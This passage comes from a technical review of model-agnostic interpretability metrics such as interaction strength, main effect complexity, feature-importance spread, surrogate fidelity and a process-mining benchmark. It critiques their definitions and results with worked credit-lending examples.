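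If the debt curve has a variance of 0.03 and scores 3, and the late-payment curve has a variance of 0.01 and scores 1, the model's MEC is their variance-weighted average, 2.5. For x₁·x₂ with independent inputs, both variances are zero and the average is undefined, so a low or missing MEC is little evidence that the model is simple when IAS is high.

The 95 percent threshold is a judgement, and Molnar and colleagues found thresholds between 90 and 99 percent visually reasonable. The choice of threshold can decide a comparison. In the example from Hiabu and colleagues, a straight line explains about 85 percent of the ALE curve for x₁, so the feature scores more than 1 at the 95 percent threshold, but it scores exactly 1 under partial dependence.

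### Seven learners on four datasets

Molnar and colleagues applied the measures to seven learning methods on four prediction tasks: bike rentals, Boston house prices, the critical temperatures of superconductors, and the age of abalone, a shellfish. The superconductivity data had 2,000 cases and 81 features.

| Model on superconductivity | Mean squared error | NF | IAS | MEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
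| Random forest | 167.4 | 81 | 0.25 | 3.0 |
| Support vector machine | 256.0 | 81 | 0.25 | 2.2 |
| Decision tree | 325.0 | 8 | 0.23 | 1.0 |
| Linear regression | 337.4 | 81 | 0.00 | 1.0 |
| Linear regression with a penalty | 351.1 | 50 | 0.00 | 1.0 |
| Boosted sum of one-feature curves | 360.3 | 14 | 0.00 | 1.7 |
| Decision tree of depth two | 417.6 | 3 | 0.22 | 1.0 |

The depth-two tree has at most three splits, yet its interaction strength (IAS) is close to that of a random forest that uses 81 features. The linear regression also uses all 81 features but has the best possible scores on the two measures other than NF. NF and IAS therefore rank the models differently on this dataset, and combining them into one ranking requires deciding which matters more.

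On the abalone data, the depth-two tree used a single feature, so it can't contain any interaction, but its IAS was 0.02. The likely cause is that some of the tree's thresholds fell inside ALE intervals, which blurs the steps. Small differences, such as the one between 0.22 and 0.25 in the table, therefore deserve little weight. The same tree had a main effect complexity of 3.0, as a curve with four flat steps should. This was the highest of all seven models on that dataset, compared with 1.7 for the random forest.

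The measures are more useful for choosing between black boxes. On abalone, the support vector machine and the random forest both had a mean squared error of 4.6. The support vector machine had nearly straight main effects (MEC 1.0 against 1.7) and weaker interactions (IAS 0.12 against 0.30), so Molnar and colleagues suggest preferring it. Linear regression, which has no interactions, had only a slightly higher error of 4.9. On bike rentals, even the random forest had an IAS of only 0.06, which suggests that a sum of curves would lose little there.

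Molnar and colleagues trained three models on 500 simulated cases to show that IAS matters to people who read plots, though they did not test any readers. As IAS rose from one model to the next, the average curve became less representative of how predictions changed for individual cases. A risk manager who saw only the average curve of a high-IAS model could therefore be wrong about many applicants.

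### Searching across model families

Because the measures apply to any model, a search program can optimize them directly. Molnar and colleagues used such a program to search for models that predict the quality of 4,870 white wines, on a scale from 0 to 10, from 11 chemical properties. The program tried 500 configurations from six model families and kept those on the trade-off frontier, where no other configuration was at least as good on prediction error, NF, IAS and MEC and better on at least one of them.

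The frontier contained 27 models. Their mean absolute errors ranged from 0.41 to 0.63, and their interaction strengths from 0 to 0.71. Molnar and colleagues highlight four of them:

| Model | Mean absolute error | NF | IAS | MEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, depth up to 8 | 0.41 | 11 | 0.64 | 4.2 |
| Boosted trees, depth up to 3 | 0.52 | 11 | 0.20 | 4.5 |
| Support vector machine | 0.58 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
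| Decision tree | 0.59 | 4 | 0.20 | 2 |

This support vector machine behaved almost like a linear formula, although people usually class such models as black boxes. Someone with query access could approximate it closely with 11 slopes and a constant. A metric based on the model family's reputation would not have shown this. However, the support vector machine had a considerably larger error than the deep boosted trees.

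### When a short tree scores badly

Molnar and colleagues acknowledge that IAS and MEC can be large for short decision trees, because neither measure accounts for a model's structure. *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* (2026) likewise separates the complexity of a model from the complexity of the function it computes.

A metric based only on queries cannot take a model's structure into account, since a tree and a network with identical outputs must get the same score. A high IAS is also a correct warning that main-effect plots may mislead. For x₁·x₂, both plots would be flat, and a reader might conclude that neither feature mattered, whether the model was a tree or a network.

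A high IAS, however, means only that a sum of one-feature curves describes the function poorly. The function may still be easy to describe in another way, as with x₁·x₂, whose whole rule can be recovered from four queries. Other forms of description have the opposite bias. For independent features spread evenly between 0 and 1, the function f = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ has an IAS of 0 and an MEC of 1, but a tree that cuts the features into a regular grid needs about 100 leaves to capture 95 percent of its variance. A measure based on the size of the approximating tree would therefore rate this sum as complex and x₁·x₂ as simple.

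IAS and MEC therefore favour additive models, such as linear regressions, over rules. This suits a lender whose staff review one plot per feature, but not one that plans to explain decisions by rules such as "high debt together with recent late payments", which a short tree expresses well. The second lender should also check how closely a short surrogate tree can match each model.

### Later measures

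IAS groups all interactions together, so a product of two features and a product of ten can both score 1. Mean dimension, a measure from statistics, distinguishes them. *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension* (Hoyt and Owen, 2020) defines it as the average number of features in a term of the decomposition, weighted by each term's share of the variance. It is 1 for a sum of one-feature curves and d for a pure interaction among d features, so x₁·x₂ scores 2.

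Estimating the mean dimension, like estimating NF, involves replacing one feature's value and recording how much the prediction changes. The mean dimension is half the average squared change, summed over the features and divided by the variance of the predictions. Hoyt and Owen studied a neural network that reads handwritten digits from 784 pixels, and found values between 1.35 and 2.0 for the ten scores it computes before its final step. Interactions among large groups of pixels therefore contributed very little to the variance of those scores.

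The definition of mean dimension assumes independent features, which credit data don't have. In *The Mean Dimension of Neural Networks*, Hahn, Feinauer and Borgonovo (2022) estimate it by swapping values between rows of an existing dataset, and acknowledge that the result loses its meaning when features depend on one another. They work around this by varying uncorrelated combinations of the features and converting each one back to the original features before querying the network. The score then describes those combinations instead of debt or income, and the combinations may still depend on one another in ways that correlation doesn't capture.

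Schneider, Bischl and Thomas (2023), in *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models*, use three proportions instead of strengths: the share of features that the model uses, the share of feature pairs that interact, and the share of features with a non-monotone effect. An effect is monotone if raising the feature never lowers the prediction, or never raises it, whatever the values of the other features. Lenders often require monotone effects, for example so that more debt never improves a credit score. If debt interacts with income and income with age, the second measure also counts debt and age as a pair, which penalises interactions among larger groups.

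The definitions refer only to the prediction function, but Schneider and colleagues mostly took the values from the models themselves, reading features and interactions from the tree splits and monotonicity from the training settings. Using the settings for monotonicity was reasonable because no practical number of queries can prove that an effect is monotone, although three can be enough to prove that it is not, if the prediction rises and then falls as the feature increases. The lender could compute only a lower bound for the vendor's trees.

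On 20 classification tasks, they searched for boosted trees that did well on these measures and on predictive performance. In 40 percent of runs, the search found a model at least as good on all four criteria as boosted trees tuned for performance alone, and better on at least one. Part of this advantage comes from the scoring rule, which counts every feature of an unconstrained model as non-monotone even if its effect happens to be monotone. Schneider and colleagues caution that a model with low values on all three measures can still be complex.

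Maximum Interpretation Decomposition changes how the curves are chosen. ALE derives each curve separately, so their sum may not be the best additive approximation of the model. The newer method, which Asashiba, Kozuma and Iwasawa (2025), in *midr*, implement as a software package, fits all the terms together to minimise the squared error. The fraction of variance left over is the uninterpreted variation ratio:

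U = E[(f − F)²] / E[(f − E[f])²]

F is the fitted sum of main effects, with or without pairwise interactions. With main effects only, U has the same form as IAS but in theory is never larger. For x₁·x₂ with normal inputs and a correlation of 0.5, U is 0.36, compared with an IAS of 0.45. Adding pairwise terms reduces U to 0. Reporting U with and without pairwise terms therefore shows how much of what the curves miss comes from interactions between pairs of features and how much comes from larger groups. Kohler, Rügamer and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving interpretable machine learning by functional decomposition of black-box models*, similarly build their decomposition so that main effects capture as much of the function as possible.

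Asashiba and colleagues applied the method to a neural network trained on 2,000 simulated cases with ten features. A sum of ten main effects and 45 pairwise terms left 0.12 percent of the variance unexplained on the training data and 0.53 percent on new data. The increase shows that the sum can overfit the model's predictions, so an auditor should report U for cases that were not used in the fit. The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of features. With 16 features and 10,000 cases, most of the algorithms they timed took between 18 and 55 seconds, but the slowest took half an hour.

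The method needs only one prediction per case, so the lender could run it on a log of past applications and the vendor's scores, without submitting any altered applications. Two models that agree on all realistic inputs get the same decomposition, which Asashiba and colleagues consider an advantage. For an audit this is also a weakness, because U could not distinguish a model that uses income from one that uses a closely correlated postcode.

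## Scores built on feature importance and surrogate models

A lender may want to know how many features drive a model's decisions and whether the same features matter for every applicant. Munoz, da Costa and colleagues (2023) propose scores for such questions in *Evaluating explainability for machine learning predictions using model-agnostic metrics*. Some scores summarise the output of explainers such as permutation importance, LIME and SHAP, while others measure how well a small tree imitates the model. They all need only queries to the model, except those based on permutation importance, which also need the true outcomes.

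Three of the four researchers, Munoz, da Costa and Koshiyama, worked for Holistic AI, an AI governance company that distributes the scores in its open-source library. The fourth, Modenesi, was at the University of Michigan. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists an early version of one score, but the OECD doesn't vet or endorse the entries. There seem to be no independent tests of the scores.

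The 2023 version compares a linear or logistic regression, a random forest and gradient boosting on two tasks: predicting the severity of Parkinson's disease from voice recordings, and using US census records (the Adult dataset) to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. A revised version, *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (2024), uses Adult and US-Crime, a dataset on crime rates in US communities. It adds a neural network and uses XGBoost for the boosted trees. Some definitions also changed, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which version it comes from.

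### Concentration of importance

The first scores assume that a model is easier to follow if it relies on few features. They divide each feature's importance by the total, which gives shares p₁ to pₙ that add up to 1, and measure how far these shares are from equal. The 2023 version uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ pⱼ ln(n·pⱼ)

D is 0 when all n features matter equally and ln n when one feature has all the importance. A related score, the spread ratio, is 1 − D/ln n, so it is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

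Suppose the shares are 0.4 for the debt ratio, 0.3 for late payments, 0.2 for income and 0.1 for age. Then D = 0.4 ln 1.6 + 0.3 ln 1.2 + 0.2 ln 0.8 + 0.1 ln 0.4 = 0.106, and the spread ratio is 0.92, so the shares are close to equal.

Holistic AI's library uses the Jensen–Shannon distance instead, which compares both the actual shares and the equal shares uⱼ = 1/n with their midpoint mⱼ = (pⱼ + uⱼ)/2:

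J = √(½ Σ pⱼ log₂(pⱼ/mⱼ) + ½ Σ uⱼ log₂(uⱼ/mⱼ))

In the example, J is 0.20. Its maximum depends on the number of features (0.74 for four, 0.93 for 24), so two models need the same feature list to be compared. The score's direction also needs checking, because it differs between two Holistic AI sources for the same library. *Source code for holisticai.explainability.plots._feature_importance* plots J under a title that equates higher values with more interpretability. *Spread Metrics*, a guide to the library, inverts the score, so a higher value means less interpretability.

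Another score is the smallest share of features that together hold 80 percent of the importance. In the example, the top two features hold 70 percent and the top three of the four features hold 90 percent, so the score is 0.75. The *Spread Metrics* guide instead defines the score as the share of features whose individual importance is at least 0.8. No feature in the example reaches that, so the score would be 0.

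The published figures also suggest a counting error. For gradient boosting on the Parkinson's data, the 2023 table gives the share of features needed to reach 80 percent of the importance as 0.053, or one feature out of 19. If one feature held that much, D would be at least 1.87. The table gives 1.77, so reaching 80 percent must have taken at least two features.

### The explainer can reverse the ranking

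Munoz and colleagues computed D twice for each model, once from permutation importance and once from the importance values of a small tree trained to imitate the model. A higher D means that importance is more concentrated.

| Data and source of the importance values | Linear or logistic regression | Random forest | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's, permutation | 2.06 | 1.46 | 1.77 |
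| Parkinson's, imitating tree | 1.79 | 2.00 | 1.99 |
| Adult, permutation | 1.27 | 1.30 | 2.32 |
| Adult, imitating tree | 3.48 | 3.46 | 3.27 |

On both datasets, switching explainers reverses the order of all three models. Some gaps are tiny and there are only three models, but a lender could not use these scores to choose between them. The order reverses partly because the surrogate tree has at most three levels of splits, so it can use no more than seven features, however many the model uses.

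Encoding affects the Adult results. The dataset has 14 attributes, but the two concentration scores are consistent with each other only if the models received about 98 columns, presumably because each category got its own. By the paper's count, gradient boosting needed five columns to reach 80 percent of the importance, and the logistic regression needed 17, more than the number of original attributes. Adding up the importance of each attribute's columns first, as Geng and colleagues did for home ownership, could change the comparison.

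Munoz and colleagues conclude that gradient boosting scored better than the simpler logistic regression on several interpretability metrics. That is a fair description of the scores, but the better scores mean that the boosted trees' error depends mostly on a few columns, not that the trees are easier to read.

Concentrated importance can even result from a fault in the model. On the Parkinson's data, the linear regression had the most concentrated permutation importance, with two measures of voice jitter at the top. One of these is, by definition, three times the other. A regression could therefore give the larger measure a weight of 100 and the smaller one a weight of −300, and the two terms would cancel for every real patient. Shuffling either column breaks the cancellation and sharply increases the error, so both columns appear important even if neither improves the predictions. This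 may well explain the regression's good score.

Concentration also does not show that an explanation is correct. XAIB's *metrics.feature importance*, the documentation of another evaluation library, describes a similar score based on entropy. An explainer gets the best score if it always gives one feature the maximum value and every other feature zero, whatever the model does. The lender could get a perfect score by blaming every refusal on the debt ratio. Checking whether the named features matter requires other tests, such as removing them and seeing whether the output changes.

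### Agreement between groups and between individuals

Rank alignment asks whether the same features matter for different groups of predictions, such as approvals and refusals. For each group g and each list length k, it compares the group's k most important features with the k most important overall, and then averages the overlaps:

RA = (1/G) Σ_g (1/n) Σₖ |top-k(g) ∩ top-k(all)| / k

G is the number of groups. The 2024 revision divides by the number of distinct features in the two lists instead of by k. If two three-feature lists share two features, the overlap is 0.67 by the first formula and 0.50 by the second.

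These scores overstate how well the rankings agree. When k equals n, both lists contain every feature, so the overlap is always 1. With four features, a group whose ranking is the exact reverse of the overall one has overlaps of 0, 0, 0.67 and 1, which average 0.42. With many features, unrelated rankings score about 0.5 on average. On the Adult dataset, logistic regression scored 0.83, the random forest 0.87 and gradient boosting 0.91. Under a stricter score that counts only features in exactly the same position, the same models scored 0.05, 0.05 and 0.18.

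The stability scores compare individuals. One of them computes the spread ratio of each person's importance values and then checks how even these ratios are across the dataset:

λ = R(R(person 1), …, R(person N))

R is the spread ratio, and the outer R first rescales its inputs to add up to 1. The score λ measures how concentrated the importance is, regardless of which features are important. If debt has a share of 0.7 and income 0.3 for one applicant, and the shares are reversed for another, both applicants have the same spread ratio and λ is a perfect 1, although a different feature matters most for each. Munoz and colleagues acknowledge this and define a second stability score that follows each feature separately.

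Values near 1 mean high stability under the formula, but the 2023 tables list 0 as the ideal and contain values such as 0.03, and the text treats small values as stable. Holistic AI's *Stability Metrics* treats a high value as consistent, while its blog post *AI transparency explainability metrics for ML predictions* says a low value means importance is similar throughout the data. In the 2024 revision, the text and tables disagree about which direction is better for both importance stability and rank consistency, a related score for how steady each feature's rank is across individuals.

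The confusion over whether low or high scores are better affects which model ranks as most stable. With LIME on the Parkinson's data, the linear regression scored 0.066, gradient boosting 0.033 and the random forest 0.031. If low is good, the regression is the least stable, even though it applies the same coefficients to every patient. Any variation in its explanations must come from the patients' values or from LIME itself. With SHAP, the three models scored about the same.

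### Changes of direction in average curves

The fluctuation ratio in the 2024 revision scores the shape of partial dependence curves, which show the average prediction as one feature changes. At each step along the curve, the prediction rises, falls or stays flat. The score is the share of neighbouring steps that differ in direction:

FR = changes of direction / pairs of neighbouring steps

A straight line scores 0. A U-shaped curve with two falling steps and two rising steps has one change in three pairs, so it scores 0.33. The one-question tree from earlier sections returns 0.10 for debt ratios up to 34 percent and 0.30 above. Sampled at 14, 24, 34, 44 and 54 percent, its curve has four steps, which are flat, flat, rising and flat. With two changes in three pairs, it scores 0.67, so a single threshold scores worse than a U-shape. Main effect complexity gives a single threshold the same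 score as a straight line.

Trees always produce stepped curves, so counting each change from flat to rising penalises all tree-based models. The size of the penalty depends on where the auditor samples the curve. For example, a curve that climbs through 11 flat levels appears to rise steadily when sampled once per level, with no changes of direction, but has 20 changes when sampled ten times per level. The score also ignores the height of the steps and, according to Holistic AI's *holisticai.explainability.metrics.fluctuation_ratio*, by default gives every feature's curve equal weight, regardless of the feature's importance.

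In the revision, the neural network has a fluctuation ratio near zero, possibly because networks often produce smooth curves or because averaging can hide interactions. For example, the product x₁·x₂ from the previous section has the highest possible interaction strength, but its average curves are flat, so it scores a perfect 0. Readers can therefore learn little from a low fluctuation ratio unless interaction strength is also low.

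The 2023 version used a different score, Explainability Ease, based on the curve's second derivative. Its formula gives a straight line a score of 0, but the tables list 1 as the ideal. On the Parkinson's data, they report 1.00 for the linear regression, 0.87 for gradient boosting and 0.63 for the random forest.

### Imitation by a three-level tree

Surrogate fidelity measures how well a decision tree with at most three levels of questions can imitate a model. For classification, the score is the share of cases in which the tree and the model agree. For numerical predictions, the 2023 version uses the tree's average relative error against the model, so lower is better. The 2024 revision uses a score for which higher is better.

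| Data | Score | Linear or logistic regression | Random forest | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's (2023) | Relative error | 0.395 | 0.337 | 0.341 |
| Adult (2023) | Agreement | 0.931 | 0.903 | 0.947 |
| US-Crime (2024) | Fidelity | 0.674 | – | 0.770 |

On all three datasets, the small tree approximated boosted trees better than it approximated the regression, which people can read without a surrogate. The random forest scored worst on Adult, so a model made of trees doesn't always score well.

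The agreement figures on Adult need a baseline. The models' precision and recall imply that each predicts a high income for only 18 to 20 percent of people, so a surrogate that always predicted "low income" would agree with them 80 to 82 percent of the time. This baseline is about one point higher for gradient boosting than for the logistic regression, while their scores differ by only 1.6 points.

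Relative error is also a problem when the model's output is close to zero. A surrogate that returns 0.02 when the model returns 0.01 is as wrong by this measure as one that returns 0.80 for 0.40. A linear regression can predict crime rates close to or below zero for safe communities, which may explain part of its low score on US-Crime.

A calculation with simple models shows that the choice of surrogate matters more. Suppose the features are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the score is the share of the variance in the model's output that the best possible surrogate reproduces.

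| Model | Three-level tree as surrogate | Linear regression as surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Tree with one question, at the midpoint | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Linear, one feature | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Linear, three equal features | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Linear, ten equal features | 0.23 | 1.00 |

A split at the midpoint captures three quarters of one feature's variance. Each path through the surrogate tree has at most three splits, so with ten equally important features the surrogate captures 3 × 0.75 / 10 of the total, or 0.225. The linear model with ten terms is transparent, but it scores far below the one-question tree. A linear surrogate reverses the order. Real features are correlated and rarely matter equally, which makes a linear model easier to approximate with a tree, so the gap should be smaller in practice.

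An experiment with a different type of surrogate supports the same conclusion. In *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation*, Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues (2023) used trees that fit a linear model in each leaf instead of a constant. They simulated an outcome equal to x₁ + 4x₂ + 3x₂x₃ plus noise, and trained a linear model with the correct interaction term and an XGBoost model on it. With one of their four algorithms, the surrogates had about 16 leaves for the linear model and 14 for XGBoost. On new data, they failed to explain 0.07 percent of the variance in the linear model's predictions and 0.91 percent in XGBoost's, so the linear model was easier to imitate this time. With only about two leaves, the surrogates left about 3.7 percent unexplained for both models.

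This reversal comes from simulated data, and Herbinger and colleagues didn't run ordinary three-level trees on the same models. Still, the reversal and the calculation together make it unsafe to treat the US-Crime result as evidence that XGBoost is easier to explain than a linear model. The 0.096 gap reflects at least two things, how simple each function is and how much it resembles a tree.

Researchers who study a single model family may prefer a surrogate that resembles the model. *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026) mainly considers tree surrogates for random forests, partly because the two are structurally similar, and includes linear regression as a contrast. Using a similar surrogate makes sense for explaining a forest, but it biases the resulting score when that score is used to rank forests against linear models.

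A larger tree would not make the test neutral. *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* (2024) proves that for any classifier and any dataset, some decision tree reproduces the classifier's answers on that dataset, if necessary by overfitting. The score therefore depends heavily on the depth limit. Without a limit, a single tree can also match any random forest or boosted tree model on every input, according to a 2020 proof by Vidal and Schiffer cited in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026). No finite tree can match a sloping line everywhere, because a tree returns only finitely many values.

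Developers can also train a model to score well on surrogate fidelity. *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Black Box Models* (2019) adds a training penalty that pushes neural networks towards functions that small decision trees can imitate. The trees agreed with the networks in 89 percent of cases on average, and a strong penalty brought agreement close to 100 percent but reduced accuracy somewhat. This helps readers who rely on the tree. But a network trained this way would outscore a linear regression on surrogate fidelity without necessarily being easier to understand.

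The 2024 revision also includes MSE degradation, a score that compares the surrogate's error on the true outcomes with the model's own. Weak models score well on it because replacing a model that predicts poorly with a surrogate adds little error. The revision's text is also inconsistent with its tables on this score and on the stability of the features that the surrogate uses.

A similar bias affects explanations of single predictions. *To trust or not to trust an explanation* warns that local fidelity, which measures how well a linear explanation matches the model near one case, may favour methods like LIME because LIME optimises that match directly. An auditor can look for the bias in surrogate fidelity by scoring both models twice, once with a small tree and once with a linear surrogate of similar size. If the vendor's trees score higher with the tree surrogate and the lender's regression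 scores higher with the linear one, the ranking depends on the surrogate.

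## A benchmark of seven classifiers on business process data

Stevens and De Smedt compared seven classifiers by scoring the explanation that each model would normally come with, which avoids having to choose a surrogate. For example, they took coefficients from a logistic regression and SHAP values from a random forest. They scored how long each explanation was and how well it agreed with the model's response to altered inputs.

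In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Process Mining*, Stevens and De Smedt (2022) gave every transparent model a perfect faithfulness score by definition. In a revised preprint of the study, they measured the transparent models too, and logistic regression ranked below three of the four black boxes on one score. They published the final version in the *European Journal of Operational Research* in 2024.

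### Predicting how a case will end

Business software records every step of a case, such as a loan application, in an event log. Process outcome prediction uses the steps so far to predict how the case will end, for instance whether the customer will receive credit.

The models use three types of attribute. Case attributes, such as the amount requested, stay fixed throughout a case. Event attributes, such as the employee in charge, can change with each step. Control-flow attributes record which steps took place. Stevens and De Smedt report results for each type because analysts usually study a process from these three angles.

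### Four scores

Parsimony is the number of attributes with a non-zero weight in the explanation, so a lower count means a simpler explanation:

C = C_event + C_case + C_control

Functional complexity is the share of predictions that change when every attribute of type t gets a new value:

FCₜ = (number of cases where ŷᵢ* ≠ ŷᵢ) / n

Here ŷᵢ is the predicted outcome for case i, and ŷᵢ* is the prediction after the change. If new control-flow values flip 30 of 200 predictions, the score is 0.15. Stevens and De Smedt adapted this score from Molnar and colleagues' count of features used. The name "functional complexity" is misleading, because the score measures how much the model depends on a type of attribute. A high value is not a fault, and Stevens and De Smedt approve of a model that uses few attributes and has high functional complexity, because its attributes are influential.

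The other two scores measure faithfulness, and both need an estimate of which attributes really matter to the model. Stevens and De Smedt use permutation importance as this yardstick. Importance ranking correlation is the Spearman correlation between the yardstick's ranking and the explanation's:

IRC = ρ(w_a, w_e)

The permutation importances are w_a, and the weights in the explanation are w_e. A value of 1 means the two rankings agree completely, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

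The level of disagreement compares the types of the top ten attributes in each ranking:

LOD@10 = √Σₜ (aₜ − eₜ)²

Here aₜ is the number of attributes of type t in the yardstick's top ten, and eₜ is the number in the explanation's top ten. The score in the study's example is 1.41, or √2, which occurs when exactly one of the ten places goes to a different type. For instance, the yardstick would get this score against an explanation with four control-flow, four event and two case attributes if it had picked five, three and two. The maximum score is 14.1. The score compares only how many attributes of each type are on the lists, so two lists with no attribute in common get a perfect 0 if they have the same number of each type.

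### Results on 13 tasks

Stevens and De Smedt used 13 prediction tasks from four sources: gynaecology patients at a Dutch hospital (four tasks), building permits in five Dutch municipalities (five), sepsis patients (three) and a manufacturer (one). The gynaecology tasks apply different definitions of the outcome to largely the same patients, so the 13 results are not independent.

The three transparent classifiers are logistic regression; a logit leaf model, which sorts cases with a decision tree and fits a logistic regression in each leaf; and a logistic rule model, which gives weights to yes-or-no rules. The black boxes are XGBoost, a random forest, a recurrent neural network and a convolutional neural network. AUC is in percent, and the mean AUC column averages the study's figures for the 13 tasks.

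| Model | Explanation | AUC on BPIC2015(1) | Mean AUC | Mean IRC | Mean LOD@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Coefficients | 93.4 | 87.1 | 0.22 | 6.72 |
| Logit leaf model | Coefficients per leaf | 93.7 | 85.8 | 0.39 | 6.50 |
| Logistic rule model | Rule weights | 89.2 | 81.8 | 0.86 | 1.35 |
| XGBoost | Tree SHAP | 88.0 | 85.9 | 0.46 | 3.22 |
| Random forest | Tree SHAP | 92.2 | 85.4 | 0.23 | 6.22 |
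| Recurrent network | Attention weights | 90.3 | 81.4 | 0.36 | 1.35 |
| Convolutional network | Attention weights | 90.7 | 81.1 | −0.07 | 4.16 |

Stevens and De Smedt look most closely at BPIC2015(1), a log of 696 building-permit cases. The classifiers predict whether a case obeys a rule about the order of two steps, sending a confirmation receipt and retrieving missing data. For this log, they recommend the logistic rule model, which uses four control-flow and two case attributes and has the best values on both faithfulness scores. Its AUC is about four points below that of logistic regression, but the gap is 19 points on one of the sepsis tasks.

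The preprint also criticises logistic regression for apparently failing to learn that the outcome depends on control flow. Its text implies that the model used no control-flow attributes, but its table lists 12.

Logistic regression had the highest mean AUC across all the tasks, and Stevens and De Smedt conclude that transparency did not reduce predictive performance. They do find a trade-off between parsimony and performance, because the four models with the shortest explanations also ranked lowest on AUC. That ranking matches the models' average position across the tasks. XGBoost is fourth from the bottom by average position but has the second-highest mean AUC, which weakens the pattern.

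### Counts before and after encoding

On BPIC2015(1), the recurrent network's explanation has 13 attributes and the random forest's has 342, a 26-fold difference in parsimony. Most of this gap comes from the encoding, because the network received 29 raw inputs while the forest received 389 encoded columns. The network's explanation covers 45 percent of its model's inputs, and the forest's covers 88 percent.

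A raw input can also be less informative than a column. If an explanation gives a high weight to "activity", a clerk learns that the steps taken so far matter, but not which ones. The forest's columns count individual steps, such as requests for missing documents. The 13 raw inputs may therefore leave out what the clerk needs, although a list of 342 columns is too long to read.

The choice of encoding can greatly change the number of columns, even for a single model family. Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable Methods for Predictive Process Analytics*, encoded a log of loan applications in several ways for XGBoost. Summarising the attributes over all steps gave 134 columns, while giving each step its own columns gave up to 1,654.

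Encoding may even have produced the trade-off between parsimony and AUC. Stevens and De Smedt suggest that the neural networks predicted worse partly because they did not receive the summaries that the other models did. The missing summaries would also shorten the networks' explanations, so the two networks would combine short explanations with weak predictions even if parsimony itself did not lower AUC.

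The study's guidelines, a flowchart called X-MOP, recommend the logistic rule model to users who care much more about explainability than performance, and neural networks to other users for whom parsimony is very important. The advice about neural networks is hard to defend, since their advantage in parsimony depends on comparing raw inputs with encoded columns.

### What the parsimony count includes

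The printed formula for parsimony counts an attribute only if its weight is above zero. Applied as written, it would leave out every attribute that lowers the predicted probability, which would favour models with signed coefficients. The accompanying text refers to non-zero weights, so the formula may contain a notation error.

A worked example in the early version supports that reading. Stevens and De Smedt give a logistic rule model that starts from log-odds of 6.35 and adds the weight of each rule that applies, out of five. All five weights are negative, between −0.97 and −10.20, so the printed formula would give a count of 0, but they report eight control-flow attributes, two event attributes and one case attribute.

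The count of 11 includes every appearance of an attribute in the rules. Only five different attributes appear, assuming that one misspelt label repeats an earlier one. A logistic regression with 11 coefficients would get the same count, although it uses 11 different attributes. The unit therefore still depends on the model family, and here it makes the rule model look more complex than a count of distinct attributes would.

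Attention weights cause a different problem, because the standard formula for them, softmax, gives every input a positive weight, however small. A count of non-zero weights therefore includes every input the attention layer covers. This probably explains why the two networks appear to use 100 percent of the event and control-flow attributes. Stevens and De Smedt interpret the figure as a sign that networks extract more from the sequence of steps, but it may have little to do with what the networks learned.

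### A faithful explanation with a low score

Logistic regression gets an IRC of 0.47 on BPIC2015(1) and 0.22 on average. Since its coefficients are faithful by construction, these low scores must come from how the study compares them with permutation importance.

Replacing one attribute's value xⱼ with xⱼ* changes the log-odds by

βⱼ(xⱼ* − xⱼ)

where βⱼ is the coefficient. The importance of an attribute therefore depends on its coefficient and on how widely its values vary, whereas a ranking by coefficients ignores the variation. In the toy credit model from the first section, the coefficients are 0.08 per percentage point of debt and 0.5 per late payment. Late payments come first by coefficient. If the debt ratio typically varies by 15 points and late payments by 0.8, the typical effects on the log-odds are 1.2 and 0.4, and debt comes first. With only these two attributes, the correlation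 would be −1, though neither ranking contains a mistake. Putting all attributes on a common scale before training would remove this problem.

The signs of coefficients can have a similar effect. Suppose three attributes on the same scale have coefficients of 0.9, 0.1 and −0.8. The third attribute ranks second by permutation importance but last by signed coefficient, so the correlation between the two rankings is 0.5. The formula for IRC doesn't include absolute values, although Stevens and De Smedt may have used them.

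Correlated attributes are a less likely cause of the disagreement. The other attributes do not appear in the expression for the change in log-odds, so correlation alone does not make the two rankings differ. But if the model gives large opposite weights to nearly identical columns, as it could with the jitter measures in the previous section, both rankings will be misleading even if the IRC is high.

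IRC also tends to be higher for models that use few attributes. Suppose a rule model uses 6 of 389 columns, and both rankings give the other 383 a weight of zero. If the explanation ranks the six in the reverse of the correct order, the correlation over all 389 columns is still 0.9998, because the two rankings agree on the 383 ties. This may explain much of the logistic rule model's average of 0.86. A logistic regression with hundreds of small coefficients lacks these ties, and tiny differences can reorder most of its list.

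LOD@10 has a related weakness. A model with six attributes cannot fill a top ten, so four places must go to attributes it does not use. And if a network takes the activity name as a single input, neither of its lists can contain more than one attribute for that name. The attribute types in the two lists will therefore tend to match whether or not the explanation is good. This may be why the recurrent network and the logistic rule model share the best average, 1.35.

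These scores can't support Stevens and De Smedt's conclusion that the models with the best predictions have the least faithful explanations, because logistic regression is one of those models. XGBoost's average of 0.46 also doesn't show that its SHAP values are only moderately faithful, since the coefficients of a logistic regression get 0.22. It would be useful to multiply each coefficient by the spread of its attribute and compare the absolute values with the yardstick. If the correlation is not close to 1, the yardstick is not ready for use on black boxes.

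### How the test changes attributes

Stevens and De Smedt describe importance, their yardstick, as a change in accuracy, but their early pseudocode computes the root mean square difference between predictions before and after changing an attribute. That version needs no true outcomes, so an auditor could compute it from queries alone. However, an attribute that changes predictions without improving them will look important.

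The pseudocode also differs from ordinary shuffling. It lists an attribute's distinct values, removes the case's current value and picks one of the rest at random. If at most one value remains, it leaves the case unchanged. A yes-or-no column has only one alternative, so it would never change and its importance would be zero.

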